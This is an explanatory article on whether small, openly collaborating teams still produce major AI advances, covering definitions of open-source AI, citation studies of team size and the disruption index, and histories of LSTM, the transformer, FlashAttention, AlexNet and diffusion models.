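# Small teams, open collaboration and credit in artificial intelligence research

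## What is meant by open, by a small group and by a breakthrough

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the effort to build computer systems that can do things people do by thinking, such as translating a text, writing a program or recognising a face. University departments once did much of this work, but large companies now build most of the leading systems, partly because of the expense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

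A common claim is that progress in AI does not depend on budgets of this size, and that a few people using openly shared code, data and models can still make discoveries that change the field. The claim is hard to test because its terms are loosely defined. "Open" can describe anything from a published article to a laboratory that does all its work in public. "Small" may refer to the number of authors or to their budget, and researchers have no agreed way of telling which discoveries changed the field.

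### Models, weights and training

A model is a program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers. A language model, for example, takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment, or token) that might come next. Inside it, layers of simple units pass numbers forward. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the strengths of its connections, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum:

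output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. Programmers choose the arrangement of the units, which they call the architecture, but nobody sets the weights by hand.

Training sets them. The weights usually start out random. A computer runs the model on an example from the training data, compares the output with the right answer (here, the word that did come next) and expresses the error as one number, the loss L. It then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

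w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. After a great many such steps, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Whoever has a copy can run the model and alter it, so arguments about openness tend to turn on the weights.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training and experiments use. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per weight per token of training text. A model with 7 billion weights that trains on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs about 4 × 10²² FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than three years to train it. A thousand such chips would take about 29 hours if they shared the work perfectly.

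Developers train models in stages. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. For general-purpose models, Bengio and colleagues describe runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to change what the model does, for instance on medical notes or worked answers to mathematics problems. It can cost very little by comparison; their survey gives a reported figure of about 10,000 dollars for fine-tuning one large model, DeepSeek-V3. A group that could never pay to pre-train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given date) may well be able to afford fine-tuning a strong model if someone else has released its weights.

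### Degrees of openness

Open release means making weights, code, data or methods public. Each of these helps outsiders in a different way. Selling access through a company's own servers, as Anthropic does with Claude, does not count, because the company keeps the weights and controls who uses them and how. Several of the examples below come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute that began in 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open.

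| What becomes public | What an outsider can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | Rebuild the method from its description | Flamingo, a Google model that outsiders cannot use at all |
| Code | Run the same procedure on other data | GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training software |
| Data | Train a different model on the same material, or search it for errors | The Common Pile, EleutherAI's collection of openly licensed text |
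| Weights | Run, study and fine-tune the finished model | DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| The full recipe | Repeat the training, or change one step and see what follows | Pythia, EleutherAI's suite of language models |
| The work itself, while it is under way | Join in, and see the failures | Marin, a project that began at Stanford University |

The rows are not quite a ladder. A group can publish a dataset and no model, or weights and no paper.

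The last row differs from the rest in its timing. Marin publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time and invites strangers to contribute, whereas a paper or a set of weights appears after the work is over and shows what the researchers choose. Under Marin's contributor guide, people log each experiment as a public issue, a numbered entry on a web page where others can comment. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on a related effort, Marin also shares its discussions and the results of failed experiments, and a non-profit called Open Athena now does most of the development. Percy Liang, the Stanford professor who created Marin, used the phrase "open development" in the title of his April 2026 talk. A more general name is open collaboration, meaning research done in public view that outsiders can join while it is under way. EleutherAI works in a similar way,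 mainly on a public Discord server where staff and volunteers mix.

### Why most "open" models are not open source

In ordinary software, "open source" has a settled meaning: anyone may read, change and redistribute the code that programmers wrote. A model has no exact equivalent of that code, since its behaviour comes from weights that no programmer wrote. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition for software, therefore wrote a separate one for AI in 2024. Under its *Open Source AI Definition*, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. For machine learning those freedoms require three things:

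1. the weights;
2. the complete code that trained and runs the model, including the code that filtered the data;
3. information about the training data, in enough detail that a skilled person could build a "substantially equivalent system".

The third item does not require developers to release all their training data. They must share whatever they legally can and say where to obtain public or purchasable material, but they may simply describe data they cannot pass on, such as medical records. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that laws permitting training on data often limit resharing it, so requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Opponents reply, correctly, that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without its data. The two sides disagree over whether the term "open source" should require that. *Reimagining Open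 Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source AI" for systems with complete training data. Similarly, a non-binding text from the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) gives models with all their data a separate label and lets developers withhold data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible.

Most models that their makers or the press call open fail even the more lenient version. When volunteers tried out the Open Source Initiative's definition, Pythia passed, as did OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok, from Elon Musk's company, did not. Some failures are a matter of licence terms. More often the developer has released the weights and little else, which makes the result an open-weight model: anyone may download it, while the training data and code stay private. (The G7 text keeps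 "open weights" for models under an unrestricted licence and calls the others "weights available"; common usage runs the two together.)

To measure how much is missing, Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria about pre-training, such as whether the developer names its data sources or states the compute used. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 criteria on average and the 14 open-source ones 16.1. None of the 27 gave access to the training code or enough to replicate the data. Islam and Zaman point out that their method accounts for part of the gap between the groups, because they sorted the models by some of the same facts that they then scored. They also studied only a selection of releases. Even so, the absence of training code from all 27 leaves little doubt that "open" usually means in practice that the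 weights are available but the training code is not.

Usage has moved the same way. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models that disclosed available training data had 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Downloads are a rough proxy for use because automated software makes many of them, though the researchers filtered out as many of these as they could.

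A small group can adapt a model or examine its internals with only the weights, but it needs the training recipe to learn why the model turned out as it did or whether training it differently would have worked better.

### Authors and resources

A small group means about ten people or fewer who did the work itself, whatever the size of their employer. This definition doesn't account for computing power or support staff. Three authors at a large company with a thousand chips count as a small group, but they can test an idea on a 7-billion-weight model in a day, while three equally able people with one chip would need three years. The authors at the company also rely on engineers who keep the machines running and may never be named on the paper.

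In 2012, Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and six colleagues at Google and Stanford described a network that learned to pick out faces and cats from unlabelled video frames. Eight authors is a small group, but the training run took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total, and few universities could have repeated it at the time. A volunteer project, by contrast, can have a great many contributors and hardly any money. An author list alone therefore does not show what resources a discovery required, so a case offered as proof of what a few people can do needs a figure for compute as well as a headcount.

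### Two tests for a breakthrough

An advance can reasonably count as a breakthrough if the builders of later leading systems adopted it, or if it raised measured performance far above what came before. Many advances meet both criteria, but some meet only one.

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described attention, a mechanism that lets a translation model give more weight to the source words most relevant to the word it is about to produce. Their system did much better than a similar neural network without attention, but only about as well as the best older statistical system for English to French, so benchmark scores alone gave no strong reason to single it out. Three years later, researchers at Google made attention the core of the transformer, the architecture that most of the best general-purpose models now use, according to Bengio and colleagues. Judged by adoption,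 attention is among the most important ideas in the field.

The 2012 network from Google and Stanford reached 15.8 percent accuracy on a test of sorting images into some 20,000 categories, a relative gain of 70 percent over the best earlier result, but builders of later image recognisers took up a different design. The general aim of learning from unlabelled data did return in language models, though with another method.

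Each test also has a bias that affects small groups. Adoption takes years to show and is visible only where developers say what they use, so it favours methods from the open literature over those that companies invented and kept secret. Scores are available sooner but can mislead. A score may jump because of extra compute rather than a new idea, or because test questions got into the training data. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined documented the overlap between test and training data well enough to meet their criterion. Developers can also report a jump without disclosing the method. In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but outsiders could not see which ideas had produced the result.

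### Three claims in one

The claim that small groups working in the open can still change AI combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

The most modest claim is that small groups can find major ideas, and a handful of well-documented cases is enough to establish it. It is harder to say whether small groups are especially good at this, because there are so many of them and a list of famous successes leaves out the thousands of small-group papers that nobody took up. Settling that question requires statistics on large numbers of papers, including failures, and a reliable history of who did the work in the important cases.

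The claim that small groups can build leading systems is much bigger. Supporting it requires comparing the system's performance with that of frontier models of the same date, and giving an honest account of what the group started from. If four people fine-tune a company's released model and the result tops a ranking, they have achieved something, but the company paid for the pre-training.

Another claim is that openness is what lets small groups do either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for the model developer Z.AI, lists among the benefits of open release that researchers with fewer resources can build on existing systems. That is plausible, and much work surely depends on access, but access may not be enough. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the example of a licence that lets anyone modify a model, although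 fine-tuning it takes more computing power than most people can get. Tse and colleagues also say that the largest open-weight models demand substantial compute and expertise. Large companies use open code and papers too, so openness could speed up the whole field without bringing small groups closer to the front. Nearly everyone in AI uses free software, so its use by a successful pair of researchers does not prove much. Testing the claim would require comparing what similar groups managed with and without access to the same code, data or weights, or before and after a release.

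## Whether small teams produce more original work than large ones

The large statistical studies of team size cover all of science, of which AI is a small part. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents spanning about five decades. The average number of authors on a science and engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5, and teams grew even in mathematics, which needs little equipment. Team papers also drew more citations than solo papers, and the gap widened over time. By the end of the period, a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to collect 1,000 citations. Teams have kept growing since. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports that the average computer science paper had 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024.

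Jones proposed in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that teams grow because knowledge accumulates. Each generation has more to learn before it reaches the edge of a field, so people can either study for longer or learn a narrower area. Those who specialise then need colleagues who know the rest. US patent records fitted this account. Over time, inventors were older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. The argument implies that teamwork is nearly necessary in mature fields, but it doesn't establish how large a team must be. Teams may also have grown because equipment became more expensive, or because researchers became more willing to list a colleague as an author.

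### The disruption index

Citation counts measure attention, and a paper can attract plenty of it by refining something already popular. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith published a measure for patents that looks instead at what later work cites alongside the original. It is now usually called the disruption index, or D. To score a paper (the focal paper), one collects all later papers that cite it or any of its references and sorts them into three groups:

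- n_i is the number that cite the focal paper and none of its references;
- n_j is the number that cite the focal paper together with at least one of its references;
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references and ignore the focal paper.

Someone who cites only the focal paper is treating it as a new starting point that has replaced its sources. Someone who cites it with its sources is treating it as an addition to them. D is therefore the share of later papers in the first group minus the share in the second:

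D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

The papers in n_k appear only in the denominator. If most later researchers still use the old sources but not the focal paper, that paper has displaced little, and its score should be near zero.

Suppose there are 100 later papers, of which 30 cite only the focal paper, 10 cite it with its references and 60 cite only the references. Then D = (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2. The score would be 1 if every later paper cited only the focal paper, and −1 if every later paper cited it with its references. Researchers call papers with positive scores disruptive and those with negative scores developmental.

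A developmental paper can still be a major achievement. In 1995 a team that included Wolfgang Ketterle used sodium gas to produce a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter that physicists had predicted in the 1920s. The work won Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, yet its D is about −0.58, because nearly everyone who cites it also cites the earlier work behind it. D measures one kind of originality, whether a piece of work replaced what it drew on. It is a poor test of whether something was a breakthrough that later builders adopted.

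### The 2019 study of papers, patents and software

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the index to a collection of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Many of these had no citations and so no score, and the main results are based on 24.2 million journal articles, 2.5 million US patents and 26,900 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For software, copying another project's code to build on it counted as a citation.

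In all three collections, D fell as teams grew. From one member to 50, the average score dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among solo papers, 8.6 percent ranked in the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers, compared with 1.4 percent of papers with ten authors. But ten-person teams were 50 percent more likely than average to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, while solo authors were about as likely to do so as teams of five.

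Large teams might attract different people or different problems, so Wu and colleagues ran regressions that compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for year and topic. The decline with team size remained, and they concluded that most of it arises as the same people move between smaller and larger teams. It also held for theoretical and empirical papers separately, and after they removed self-citations. Self-citations push papers towards a developmental score, and their share rises from 2.9 percent for solo papers to about 30 percent for teams of 50 or more. These checks do not rule out that a scientist with an unusual idea prefers to pursue it with one colleague, in which case the idea would determine the size of the team.

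Small teams in the study also drew on older and less popular work, and their work was recognized later. But among papers that acknowledged a grant from one of five government funding bodies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. The researchers suggest that this may be because reviewers are cautious, or because people who must answer for a plan stick to it.

Teams of one to ten people wrote 98 percent of the articles. If ten is the upper limit for a small group, the study mostly compares very small groups with slightly bigger ones, and it provides little evidence on how a group of eight compares with a company department of several hundred.

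### Lone inventors

Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010). Using more than half a million patents, they found that people who worked alone were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce a failure. Their explanation is that teams have more varied knowledge to combine, which raises the chance of an outstanding result, and that team members criticise one another's ideas, which weeds out bad ones.

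Most of the conflict comes from measuring different outcomes. Singh and Fleming defined breakthroughs and failures by how many citations a patent received. In the 2019 study, too, citations to patents rose with team size, while D fell. A lone inventor can therefore be less likely to produce a heavily used invention but more likely to produce one that displaces its predecessors.

A difference in the samples matters more for anyone deciding how to work. The 2019 comparison covered only work with at least one citation, which excluded about a third of the papers in its database, whereas Singh and Fleming included the failures. If solo authors write more than their share of ignored papers, the odds that a solo project will be disruptive are worse than they appear in the 2019 figures. And if a breakthrough means work that later builders adopted, citations are probably the better measure, because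 people who take up a method tend to cite it whether or not they also cite its sources. The citation evidence favours teams over individuals, although a team of three still counts as small.

### Long reference lists

Larger teams write papers with longer reference lists, and a longer list can lower D even when the research is the same. Suppose the example paper had also cited a popular textbook. Of the 30 later papers that cite the example paper but none of its original references, five cite the textbook, so they move from n_i to n_j. Another 300 papers cite the textbook but not the example paper, so they join n_k. The score falls from 0.2 to (25 − 15) / (25 + 15 + 360) = 0.025.

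Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, rewrote the formula to show what happens as reference lists grow:

D = [(n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j)] × 1 / (1 + R), where R = n_k / (n_i + n_j)

The part in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, but R has no upper limit and rises with the length of reference lists, which pulls D towards zero. In the original example, D is 0.5 × 1/2.5 = 0.2. The journal *PNAS* provided a natural experiment when it began publishing some articles in a longer, online-only format in 2011. These articles averaged 57 references, against 41 for the others, with similar team sizes and citation counts. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the entire difference.

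Petersen and colleagues then reanalysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, holding the numbers of references and citations constant. D now rose with team size, but only just. The gap between teams of two and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they regard as noise. (In the body of their paper the slope turns positive at three authors; the abstract puts the change at eight.)

They also object to the use of percentiles. Most papers have scores very close to zero, so a tiny change in D moves a paper past millions of others. In the 2019 study, for example, review articles have a mean score of −0.0009, at about the 46th percentile, and the research articles they review have a mean of 0.0008, at about the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1 therefore covers about 30 percentiles, so a fall of 70 percentiles is smaller than it sounds.

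Petersen's group had counted only citations from a paper's first five years. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* by running the same regression on papers from six different years, all with citations up to 2020. The slope was again positive at five years, but negative at ten years or more. It also changed sign when they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 at five years and again at about twenty, so differences between the samples do not explain the change. In their view, small teams need a decade or more for their most original work to gain recognition.

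*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) later challenged the finding that small teams are more disruptive. Huang and Xie analysed 47 million papers and randomly deleted references from those by larger teams until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. Average D then rose with team size at every citation window from two to thirty years. But deleting references raises D, and only the larger teams' papers lost any, so the procedure may have created some of the increase. Huang and Xie present the result as a diagnosis of the index, not as proof of a causal effect. Their simpler comparison, which plots D against the number of references separately for each team size, seems more informative. The curves nearly coincided, and D differed much less between team sizes than between short and long reference lists.

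They also proposed a replacement, 1D, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. To validate it, they checked how often each measure ranked a prizewinning paper above an ordinary one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. For papers behind the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, 1D ranked the winner higher 94 percent of the time and D 79 percent. For computer science papers with "test of time" awards, the figures were 94 and 55 percent.

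Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, answered that 1D is biased in the opposite direction. If N later papers cite the focal paper, a of them also cite a given reference, and b others cite only that reference, then the score against that reference is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

The score is negative only if a is more than half of N, so a reference with fewer than N/2 citations cannot give a negative score. If a focal paper has 1,000 citations and a reference has 400, the score is (1,000 − 800) / 1,000 = 0.2 even when all 400 papers cite both. Most references have few citations, so a long reference list adds many positive scores to the average. The sodium condensate paper scores +0.61 under 1D. Of 107 Nobel papers with a negative D, 106 have a positive 1D.

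The same formula may explain why 1D identifies prizewinning papers so well. These papers tend to be heavily cited, and a heavily cited paper gets a high score almost regardless of how later authors treat its sources. Larger teams also get more citations, so some of the rise in 1D with team size may reflect those extra citations.

Lin and colleagues defended the 2019 result by comparing papers with equal numbers of references, at 20, 30 and 40. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were more likely than solo authors to write papers in the bottom 5 percent of D. This supports the original title's claim that large teams develop science, but not its claim that small teams disrupt it, because solo authors could write fewer strongly developmental papers without writing more disruptive ones. Team size seems to make little difference to the average paper's D when reference lists are of equal length.

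### Missing references

Another well-known criticism of the index hardly affects the finding on team size. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) disputes a claim by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk that science as a whole has become less disruptive since 1945. A paper with no recorded references has n_j = 0 and n_k = 0, so a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed. These errors are more common among older papers, and without them the decline almost vanished.

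Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline persists when papers without references are excluded. They added that a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research, and that the sample included 26 Dr. Seuss books. Whichever side is right about the decline, missing references cannot by themselves explain the pattern by team size, because Huang and Xie excluded every paper with fewer than five references and still found that unadjusted D fell as teams grew.

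### Teams spread over several cities

Distance may also affect originality, which matters for groups such as EleutherAI that work together mainly through online chat. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams based in one city with teams spread over two or more, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. The share of papers with a positive D fell from 28 percent when all members were in the same place to 22 percent when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, it fell from 67 to 55 percent.

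Most of that gap reflects other differences between the teams. After controls for field, period, team size, career age, individual authors and other factors, the figures were 20.4 and 19.5 percent for papers, and 58.2 and 56.5 percent for patents. Petersen and colleagues point out that the controls did not include the number of references. That omission could matter for papers, where the remaining gap is less than one percentage point.

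The findings on who did what do not depend on D. Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 statements from four journals in which authors describe their contributions. The same scientist helped conceive the research in 63 percent of cases when the team was in one city and 51 percent when it was not, but was about as likely to perform experiments in either case. Distance also widened the gap between senior and junior people. In remote teams, two authors with equal citation records conceived the research together 33 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent when one had about 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In teams that shared a city, such gaps had almost no effect.

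These results apply only partly to online AI projects. A remote team in the study could be two professors who had known each other for years and met at conferences, and many of the papers are older than the internet. Members of an open project may never meet, but they share a running written record, which two laboratories working together in 1985 did not have. Newcomers to such a project will still probably find it easier to run an experiment than to influence which experiments the project chooses.

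### Evidence from AI itself

The 2019 study is weak evidence about AI. Its pattern held in about 90 percent of disciplines, and the only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because their database covered only journals, while computer scientists publish mostly at conferences. They may be right, but the study still did not establish a small-team advantage in computer science, the field to which AI belongs. The software results do not establish one either, because 69 percent of the projects had the maximum score of 1 and the index could not distinguish among them.

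Long reference lists also make the index less useful in this field. At NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, the average list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to about 61 in 2022, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), and the number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. In Huang and Xie's data, average D turns negative at about 11 references and is nearly flat beyond 30, so a typical recent AI paper is in the range where the index distinguishes least. And if small teams do need ten years for recognition, it is too early to score work published after 2016, including the transformer and nearly all work on large language models.

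Novelty measures avoid the wait because they are based on whether a paper combines ideas or sources that rarely occur together. Small teams have no simple advantage on these measures. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) describes past findings on team size as inconsistent and cites one in which novelty rises with size and then falls. The 2019 study found a similar pattern for science in general. Unusual combinations became slightly more common up to about ten authors, then fell sharply to below the single-author level.

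Studies that test team size against originality within AI alone are hard to find. The closest is *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which covers 25 years of AI papers. Teams made up entirely of company researchers were more likely to write highly cited and disruptive papers, and several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models. University teams wrote most of the papers and were several times more likely to write unconventional ones. Both advantages remained after controlling for team size, subfield, seniority and prestige.

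Company teams tend to be larger. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, found that university papers averaged 3.97 authors in 2021 and about 5 in 2025, and that industry papers had substantially more. But the differences that Liang and colleagues found remain at equal team sizes, so team size cannot fully explain them. Computing power, data and engineering support are other plausible explanations.

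*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on disruption, summarises a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) of 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021. The longer researchers spent in industry after leaving a university, the less disruptive and less novel their papers became. Company teams could still produce highly disruptive papers on average if companies hire people who were already doing unusually disruptive work.

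## AI advances made by one person or a few, and those that took many

Citation studies cannot settle whether small groups still change AI, but small groups have produced at least five advances that builders of later leading systems adopted. Two people described long short-term memory in 1997, three built AlexNet in 2012, and eight designed the transformer in 2017. Three got diffusion models to produce good images in 2020, and five wrote FlashAttention in 2022. Each group started from other people's methods, and some used data or hardware that a group of that size could not have produced.

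### Long sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In principle it can use information from much earlier in the sequence, but training failed over long gaps. Training has to pass an error signal back through every step between a late prediction and the early word that affects it, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 increases it nearly 14,000-fold. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, supervised by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

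They published a solution, *Long Short-Term Memory* (LSTM), in 1997, by which time Schmidhuber was at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano. Their network has memory cells that keep their contents by default:

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

Here c_t is the cell's value at step t, g_t is a candidate for storage, and i_t is a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the candidate is added to the cell. A similar gate controls how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network. Because the old value carries over with a factor of exactly 1, the error signal can travel back through the cell without shrinking or growing.

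Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested LSTM on artificial problems. In one of them, a network with only 93 weights learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence of about 1,000. Such work needed no special hardware or outside data, so it is the clearest example here of an advance made by two people. But others helped make LSTM useful. In 1999 Felix Gers and Fred Cummins, working with Schmidhuber, added a gate that lets a cell clear its contents, and large companies later supplied the data and engineering for speech recognition and translation. Twenty years after the original paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) still described LSTM as among the leading methods for language.

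By then its main drawback was speed. AI chips are fast because they do many calculations at once, but a recurrent network cannot start on word 100 until it has finished word 99. Vaswani and colleagues, eight researchers working at Google, removed the recurrence and kept only attention. In their transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with every token's key to get a relevance score, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (a function called softmax does this), and takes the weighted sum of the values:

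Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole sequence, and d_k is the length of a query. Dividing by √d_k stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Any two tokens connect in a single step, however far apart they are, and the chip can process all the tokens together during training. The formula doesn't depend on word order, so the designers added a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position.

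The hardware was modest. One machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips trained the smaller model in 12 hours and the larger in three and a half days. For English to German, the larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result, 26.4, came from several models combined. The smaller model was worse than several older systems at English to French. The training times cover only the final runs. The team also tried "countless model variants", which takes far more computing than training the final design alone.

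Most parts of the Transformer, the model introduced in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), already existed. Attention came from the 2014 work of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, and other researchers had already applied it within a single text for reading comprehension and summarization. The training method, the shortcut connections between layers and the 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs were all public. The team's new step was to rely on attention alone, and they released their code.

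The transformer's own drawback is that it compares every token with every other. A text of 16,384 tokens yields about 268 million scores each time the network applies the formula, or roughly half a gigabyte at two bytes each. Many researchers tried to save time by calculating only some of the scores, or approximating them, but their programs often ran no faster. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued that the bottleneck was moving data rather than arithmetic. An Nvidia A100 chip has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory, plus a tiny amount of on-chip memory about ten times as fast. Standard programs wrote the whole table of scores to main memory and read it back.

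FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory and never stores the whole table. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, which the program does not yet have when it handles the first block. It therefore keeps a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ, and corrects them as blocks arrive. For two blocks:

m = max(m₁, m₂)
ℓ = e^(m₁−m) · ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m) · ℓ₂

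The result is exact. The program recalculates the scores when they are needed later in training, because that is faster than fetching them. In one test on a GPT-2-type model, the number of arithmetic operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Training a small GPT-2 on eight A100 chips took 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 days using Nvidia's Megatron-LM software.

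The five authors worked at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, and they describe their two main techniques as well established. Others had already worked out how to calculate softmax in pieces. Dao and colleagues began with attention code that Nvidia had published, and the engineer who wrote it answered their questions, which is good evidence that openness can help a small group directly. They then published their own code, which is now part of PyTorch, the most widely used software for AI research. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, puts the typical gain over standard code at two to three times and credits FlashAttention with making exact attention about as fast as the approximations.

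### Images

AlexNet had three authors, but it depended on a dataset that tens of thousands of people helped label. Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet project at Princeton in 2007. Her team took categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and collected candidate photographs for each from search engines. Search results contain many mistakes, so the team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to check them. Each worker saw a category's definition and a set of photographs, and marked those that showed the object.

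Workers made errors and disagreed, especially over fine distinctions such as whether a cat was Burmese. The team therefore had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, and used their level of agreement to decide how many votes the remaining images needed. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2008 and 2010, and the collection grew to more than 14 million images. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet does not include any of the workers among its six authors.

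From 2010 the project ran an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, with 1.2 million labelled images for training. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in 2012. Their system was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed the basic design in 1980, and Yann LeCun and others had trained such networks since the late 1980s.

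AlexNet was much larger than most of its predecessors, with 60 million weights. Krizhevsky wrote fast code for graphics processing units (GPUs) and split the network between two gaming cards, each with three gigabytes of memory, because it did not fit on one. Training took five to six days. The team also used two techniques from earlier work in Hinton's group: a simpler unit that learned faster, and dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep the network from memorizing its examples. The system's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The 15.3 percent figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet.

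Image recognition researchers followed the approach of AlexNet, which was trained on two gaming cards, rather than that of the cat-finding network that Google and Stanford researchers described the same year. AlexNet's good idea mattered more than the other project's much bigger computing budget. The expensive part of AlexNet was the labelled data, which Li's team had already paid for and released.

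Generating images is a different problem, because there is no single right answer to learn. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a network to remove noise from pictures, then used it to create new ones. During training, a computer takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first of 1,000 steps to nearly 0 at the last, so the picture gradually disappears. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction:

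L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

To make a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times. Each time, it removes a little of the noise the network predicts and then, except at the last step, adds some fresh noise.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues had introduced diffusion models in 2015, borrowing the idea from thermodynamics, but nobody had shown that they could make high-quality pictures. Ho and colleagues connected them with a method that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had published in 2019, which led them to the simple loss above. On small colour images, the loss taken directly from the theory gave an FID of 13.5 (a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones; lower is better). The simple loss gave 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of the best comparable model.

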